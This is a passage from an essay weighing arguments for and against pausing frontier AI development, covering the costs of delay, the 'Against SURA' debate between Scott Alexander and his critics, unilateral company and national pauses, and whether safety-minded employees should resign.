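About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's 8 billion. Even if superintelligence immediately ended all death, delaying it for a year would lead to about as many deaths as adding 0.75 percentage points to the risk of human extinction. On this assumption, a ten-year delay would be worth it if it lowered that risk by more than about 7.5 points. The AI Futures Project puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10–30%, and Scher and colleagues say that many experts put it at about 10%. Someone who thought the risk was 2% should, on the same assumption, reject a ten-year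 delay. This rough calculation leaves out the future generations who would never live if humanity went extinct, and including them would favour a much longer delay.

In practice the loss from a delay would be smaller than this, because people would keep the benefits of existing AI and Plan A would add many more. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with him, report that the economy in the scenario still roughly doubles every year during the slowdown. But that growth comes from using AIs as capable as top human experts, so the benefits depend on the guarded data centres working as planned. Plan S reduces that risk by giving up more of the benefits.

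A halt would also carry political risks, because governments with the power to count chips and interview researchers could abuse it. Scher and his colleagues admit this, but answer that superintelligence built in the current race might leave one to ten people in control of it, with few ways for anyone else to stop them.

### What the extra time would be for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei explains why he thought slowing down made little sense in 2023. He says the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?", which is close to the rejoinder. He argues that the models of 2023 couldn't scheme or act on their own in any coherent way, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when people don't.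 He would use the time to improve alignment, testing, day-to-day operations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

If he is right, a pause is compatible with empirical iteration, because developers could keep iterating on models no more capable than those they already have. A defender who accepts the 2026 argument for pacing therefore can't use premise 2 against a pause, unless the important lessons come only from models that don't exist yet.

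Plan S would allow much of this work. In the experiment where AI agents devised fixes for ten alignment failures, each attempt trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, each attempt took about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations and all 1,601 took about 3 × 10²¹, which is below the threshold at which training would need approval. The agents ran on an existing frontier model, which the draft would let people keep using. Larger experiments could be harder to accommodate, because inspectors would allow only approved methods in monitored training runs, and a new way of making a model honest might also make it more capable. Negotiators would need to word an exemption for alignment research carefully.

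A pause wouldn't remove the objection about first attempts, because even ten years of studying today's models would leave people unsure how a much more capable one would behave. But they could take the next step with far better ways of detecting deception, and they would have time to notice that a method had failed. Two more years of iteration on the same models would also test Amodei's claim that they are a gold mine. If new findings stopped after six months, that would be a reason to try something else.

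One commenter on Plan A, like Yudkowsky and Soares, wants to use a long halt to make people more intelligent and then let them decide about superintelligence. The commenter thinks humanity may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. One of the plan's authors replied that raising everyone's intelligence enough would almost certainly take more than 30 years, partly because most people would first have to stop finding the idea weird and abhorrent. The AI Futures Project doubts that a halt would last that long.

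The AI Futures Project says people should prefer Plan S if they expect the deal to be stable and think more capable AIs either wouldn't help much with safety or would be too dangerous. It thinks the best version of Plan S would pause for several years and then resume with a plan, so it would not be very different from Plan A. Both plans begin with a halt to new models while researchers study existing ones, and their findings would help show whether it is safe to go further.

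## Refusing to build, alone if necessary

Plan A and Plan S both depend on governments, but a company can stop training new models on its own, and an engineer can resign at any time. A defender can therefore hardly call "I wouldn't build it" an infeasible answer to "what would you do instead?" Even a complete shutdown may be possible. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, argues that it would be legal for Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, though its author is less sure about OpenAI.

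A defender has to argue instead that refusing would achieve nothing, or that it would make things worse. Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, argued that it would make things worse in *Against SURA*, and the replies continued into December 2026. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", his name for a position he thinks has become the consensus among many people worried about AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition, which has three planks:

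- Companies that take alignment seriously must stop, even if they expect the race to go on without them.
- Employees who take it seriously should quit, whatever their job and even if they think their company is morally better than its competitors.
- Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect other countries to keep racing.

Alexander adds that SURA has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

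### Alexander's case

Alexander also wants AI development to pause, as long as everyone pauses together. He uses "Plan A" for any plan that works towards a global pause, including Plan S, and "Plan C" for everything else. In the version of Plan C he hopes for, the safety-minded companies get ahead of the careless ones, agree on a pause among themselves when AI is about to become really dangerous, and use the time their shared lead gives them to work on alignment.

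He thinks a global pause is the best outcome but probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of survival therefore lies in this fallback. The fallback requires people inside the leading companies who care about alignment, and SURA tells those people to leave. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees would object to an unsafe release. If half of them quit, and only one in twenty of their replacements would object, the number who would object falls to 105.

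Alexander also thinks that SURA makes a global pause less likely. His older Astral Codex Ten satire, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, suggests one way this could happen. In it, a supporter keeps asking for a mutual, enforceable pause, and an opponent keeps replying that China would win if America paused alone. The supporter insists that nobody is proposing a unilateral pause. If prominent campaigners start to propose one, opponents will find it easier to dismiss a mutual one too.

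Mowshowitz thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" not to stop. He agrees that a pause may well fail and that the world as a whole should prepare for that, and he considers this Alexander's best point. But he doesn't think each person or group has to work on both plans. He also doubts that the plans conflict as much as Alexander says, and tentatively expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even the fallback. For instance, a company that fears losing its best researchers has a reason to raise its safety standards.

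### Putting numbers on the trade-off

Suppose a global pause gives humanity a 0.9 chance of survival. If p is the probability of a pause and f is the chance of survival under the fallback, the overall chance is

0.9p + (1 − p)f.

The table below applies this to two views of the fallback, using invented numbers. In both, SURA doubles the chance of a pause but makes the fallback more dangerous.

| | Chance of a global pause | Survival under the fallback | Overall survival |
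|---|---|---|---|
| Safer fallback, without SURA | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Safer fallback, with SURA | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Dangerous fallback, without SURA | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Dangerous fallback, with SURA | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

SURA lowers the overall chance of survival if the fallback is fairly safe and raises it if the fallback is dangerous. It does proportionally more damage to the dangerous fallback, cutting survival there by a quarter rather than a fifth, but someone who expects the fallback to fail anyway has less to lose by weakening it. If SURA always doubled the chance of a pause from 0.10 to 0.20 and cut survival under the fallback by a fifth, it would be worth doing whenever the fallback gave less than about a 0.35 chance of survival.

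People who disagree about SURA may therefore disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the fallback well below 0.35, and someone impressed by Leike's audit results might put it well above.

The verdict also depends on how far advocacy shifts each number, which nobody has measured. If the fallback falls from 0.50 to 0.40, SURA has to raise the chance of a pause to 0.28 to break even. If it falls from 0.20 to 0.15, a rise to 0.16 is enough. If SURA moved both numbers in the same direction, the difficulty of alignment wouldn't affect the verdict, provided a pause was still the safer outcome. SURA would do harm if, as Alexander believes, it made a pause less likely as well as weakening the fallback. It would help if it improved the fallback, as Mowshowitz expects, and also made a pause more likely.

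In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) says she thinks people around her worry far too much about involving the public and about stopping AI more than necessary. She thinks that if people stopped AI development, they would be unlikely to leave it stopped for an extremely long time. She compares the worry that they would to that of someone on fire who won't let anybody put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. If she is right, the "raise awareness" half of SURA is fairly safe. But that doesn't answer Alexander's point about staff, because the damage there comes from people leaving.

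### Whether the fallback differs from racing

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, argues that the fallback differs little from an ordinary race. Buterin co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and has admired Alexander since his teens. He compares Plan C with an openly nationalistic post by an American technology entrepreneur. He says the tone is very different, but under both plans the good side would build powerful AI as fast as possible, before the bad side does. He says he has only medium confidence in his argument, and thinks anyone more confident than that about the future of AI is crazy.

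On paper the two differ at the end, when the companies in Plan C would stop and work on alignment, releasing their AI only just before a careless rival caught up. Until then, an outsider couldn't tell a company following Plan C from one that simply wanted to win. The company would then have to hold back just when its model was most valuable. Suppose Plan C needs three companies to hold back, and each does so with probability 0.7, independently of the others. All three then hold back only about 34% of the time. If humanity's chance of survival is 0.7 when all three hold back and 0.2 otherwise, the fallback gives about 0.37 overall, hardly better than the 0.35 at which SURA became worth doing.

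There is a little evidence that companies will give up part of a lead. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post about Anthropic, quotes Amodei as saying that the company held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026. He thought this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But keeping a model from customers is easier than not using it to build the next one, and Plan C may require both.

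The companies would also have to race to get the lead. Suppose racing brings dangerous AI forward from 36 months away to 24, but widens the lead from four months to ten. Alignment researchers lose twelve months before the danger arrives and gain six months of lead, so racing helps them only if a month of lead is worth more than two earlier months. It might be, since Amodei thinks researchers learn far more from advanced models than from weak ones. But governments could also use the earlier months to negotiate a pause.

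Buterin's deeper objection is moral. He takes from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s the principle that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Alexander once praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks Plan C abandons this ideal. A rule such as "build it if you are more careful than your rivals" has the same weakness, because any developer can believe it qualifies.

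Nick Bostrom and two colleagues at Oxford described a related problem, the unilateralist's curse, in 2016. Suppose going ahead is a mistake, and each of five developers independently has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding that its involvement would make the world safer. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

Alexander answered Buterin on X, and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the part of his reply about bargaining. Alexander wrote that his first choice was still a pause by everyone, including governments, and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepted that those companies might fail to agree on one, but said he had never suggested that people should then press the better side to "unilaterally surrender".

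### A pause that can end

Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a company can stop alone without surrendering. He thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea and admitted it deep in his post. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If the pause doesn't lead others to stop, the company resumes training.

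This risks much less than a permanent stop. Suppose, as before, that the fallback gives a 0.50 chance of survival and a global pause gives 0.9. If one company's permanent stop lowers the fallback to 0.40, stopping is worthwhile only if it has at least a 20% chance of bringing about a global pause. If a three-month pause lowers the fallback only to 0.48, a chance of about 5% is enough. Alexander's definition of SURA excludes this version, because the company knows what it will do if the race continues. He and Irving may therefore disagree less about what companies should do than the titles of their posts suggest.

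Governments have tried something similar with nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to join him. It refused, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw short-range nuclear weapons from its overseas bases and ships, and eight days later Gorbachev announced similar cuts. Relations between the two countries were much better by then, so a first move may work mainly when the other side already wants to stop. After Altman and Musk endorsed pacing in September 2026, an AI company that moved first had more reason to hope its rivals would follow than it would have had a year earlier.

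Irving thinks it is easier for a company to pause first than to promise that it will pause if the others do, because the promise commits it to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would respond, and companies seldom act on such evidence. A company that pauses first needs only to make its own decision. It can define the pause in terms of its own teams, and work out later with other companies and countries how to make the definition compatible with theirs. It would still face ambiguous evidence when deciding whether to resume, but if it couldn't make up its mind, it would stay paused, whereas a company waiting for others to go first would carry on training.

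A pause also has to be visible to persuade anyone. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic postponed its next large training run from November to January, moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, and continued its smaller experiments. This resembles a limited version of Irving's pause, but its length depends on Anthropic's own safety work rather than on what its rivals do. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts. Embedded evaluators could confirm both dates if Anthropic let them publish what they saw.

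*A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that a company should go further, and claims that the company could then do much more safety research. Its researchers could make deals for access to other companies' latest models. Money would be a problem, since a closed company has no customers, and one that keeps selling an old model will lose its customers as rivals improve. Irving's company could avoid this problem if the pause was short.

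### A country on its own

Alexander's third plank is about countries, and the usual objection to it concerns China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the Americans, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. It compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. If American companies delayed releasing each new model by an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change.

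Limiting the computing power that American companies use would set them back more. ChinaTalk still expects them to keep some of their lead, because each step up in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so even a large cut causes a shorter delay than it might seem. If a company's computing power normally grows fourfold each year, halving it sets the company back six months. That delay alone would erase nearly all of a six- or seven-month lead, so ChinaTalk's conclusion depends on Chinese companies also slowing down when they have less American progress to follow.

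ChinaTalk takes all this as support for American regulation without an agreement with China. It doesn't support all of Alexander's third plank, which includes an outright ban. If the United States stopped altogether and never resumed, China would eventually overtake it, even with no one to follow. A limited American slowdown is much easier to defend, as is a limited pause by a company.

### Choosing the lesser evil

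In his answer to Buterin, Alexander compared SURA to several cases of one side giving up while the other carries on. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and wouldn't want their candidates to drop out halfway through a race. He thinks war is evil, but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but doesn't think one should do so while its enemies keep theirs. He hates Twitter, but stays on it because he thinks bad people would otherwise dominate public debate. He admits that none of these comparisons is perfect.

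Ben Pace thinks comparisons to Ukraine's army leave out the main difficulty, which is that the better side in the AI race is also building the thing that could kill everyone. Ukraine's army, by contrast, protects Ukrainians if it wins. In one of Pace's comparisons, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. In another, a country races to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction before a worse country can. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the worse group should then reward the better one.

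This does show what is wrong with the Ukraine comparison. But in Pace's examples, the government can stop both groups and has already dealt with the worse one. Under Premise 1, nobody can do this with AI. If the Mexican government could stop only the citizens' militia, and doing so would let the cartels take power, it would be much harder to say what it should do. Alexander assumes that the better side's victory would be reasonably safe, so his comparisons will convince only people who already think the fallback has a good chance of working.

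### Acts that are wrong even if someone else would do them

Some critics would refuse to take part even if the calculations favoured it, because they think certain acts are wrong whether or not somebody else would do them anyway. Mowshowitz says he is not a deontologist (someone who judges acts by moral rules and not only by their results), but he thinks that building something that might kill everyone is evil by a deontologist's standards.

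The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Someone who judges only by results should tell George to take the job. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George's actions and convictions as just one more way of bringing about results.

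Ordinary moral judgments often match Williams's view. A getaway driver can't excuse himself by pointing out that the gang had another driver. The people whom AI puts at risk haven't agreed to the risk and can't opt out. If a system has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion of them, the expected number of deaths is 80 million.

One reply is that a rule against exposing strangers to any risk of death would forbid driving to work. So the rule needs a threshold, and people who disagree about the size of the risk will disagree about whether a company has crossed it. But many people who work on AI think the risk is much higher than anyone would accept from a driver, which weakens this reply as a defense of the companies.

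Another reply is harder to answer. Suppose the chance of extinction is 0.30 if a careful company stays out and 0.25 if it takes part. Taking part then gives everyone alive a better chance of surviving, including everyone whose rights the rule is supposed to protect. Refusing for their sake is odd if each of them would want the company to go ahead. George might reason this way too if he could quietly make the weapons less deadly.

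But the argument for taking part applies only if doing so lowers the total risk, and a second developer normally adds a danger of its own. The company is also judging its own case, with a great deal of money at stake. Even people who don't think building dangerous AI is wrong in itself therefore have good reason to require strong evidence before anyone relies on the argument.

### The employee's choice

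An employee who resigns slows research far less than a company that stops its whole research programme, because the company loses only the difference between the employee's work and their replacement's. Suppose someone does one five-hundredth of a company's capabilities research, and the company needs four months to find an equally good replacement. Their resignation delays the research by about six hours. If their job were alignment research instead, the company would lose about six hours of alignment work. On these numbers, one resignation does little good or harm, and Alexander's objection becomes serious only when many people leave or their replacements care less about safety.

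Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* lists attention-getting resignations that year among the causes of a "reckoning" over AI. It mentions an Anthropic engineer, presumably Coxon, who puts the chance of human extinction from AI by the end of the decade above 10%. A resignation like this can have a large effect only through publicity. Mowshowitz thinks quitting a leading company and raising the alarm obviously works. It is hard to tell how much Coxon achieved. Amodei published his first essay on pacing the same month, but gave other reasons for his change of mind.

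Money affects how seriously people take such warnings. Employees of AI companies often hold shares in them, and someone who resigns but keeps the shares still profits if the company wins the race. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195*, published the day Anthropic first sold shares to the public, that Coxon has pledged to donate his. Giving up the money is good evidence that he is sincere, though it doesn't show that he is right about the risk.

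Some campaigners think employees who care about safety shouldn't be at these companies at all. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Shapira interviews Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US. She tells him, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." She calls Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who wrote about first critical tries, a sellout for joining the company. Her organisation campaigns for an international treaty, so she isn't proposing quitting as a substitute for a global pause. But if her view spread, the fallback of refusing to build would lose many of the people it depends on.

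Pace also ends with an employee whose company worked on AI safety while a competitor built a doomsday device. The company now plans to build one too, because its people are more upstanding and slightly better at safety. Pace asks whether the employee should stay or quit and condemn both companies. The answer could depend on the job. Someone whose work makes the device more powerful has little reason to stay, since by their own account they are adding to the danger and the company can replace them. Someone who could delay an unsafe release, or tell outside evaluators about it, might do more good by staying. They would need to decide in advance what would make them leave, because the pay and the friendships will make leaving easy to put off.

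Joseph Rotblat made this choice in 1944. He had joined the American atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and he left when he learned that it wouldn't. He gave only personal reasons at the time, and the project carried on without him. His influence came later, when he spoke out against nuclear weapons and helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to control them. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.
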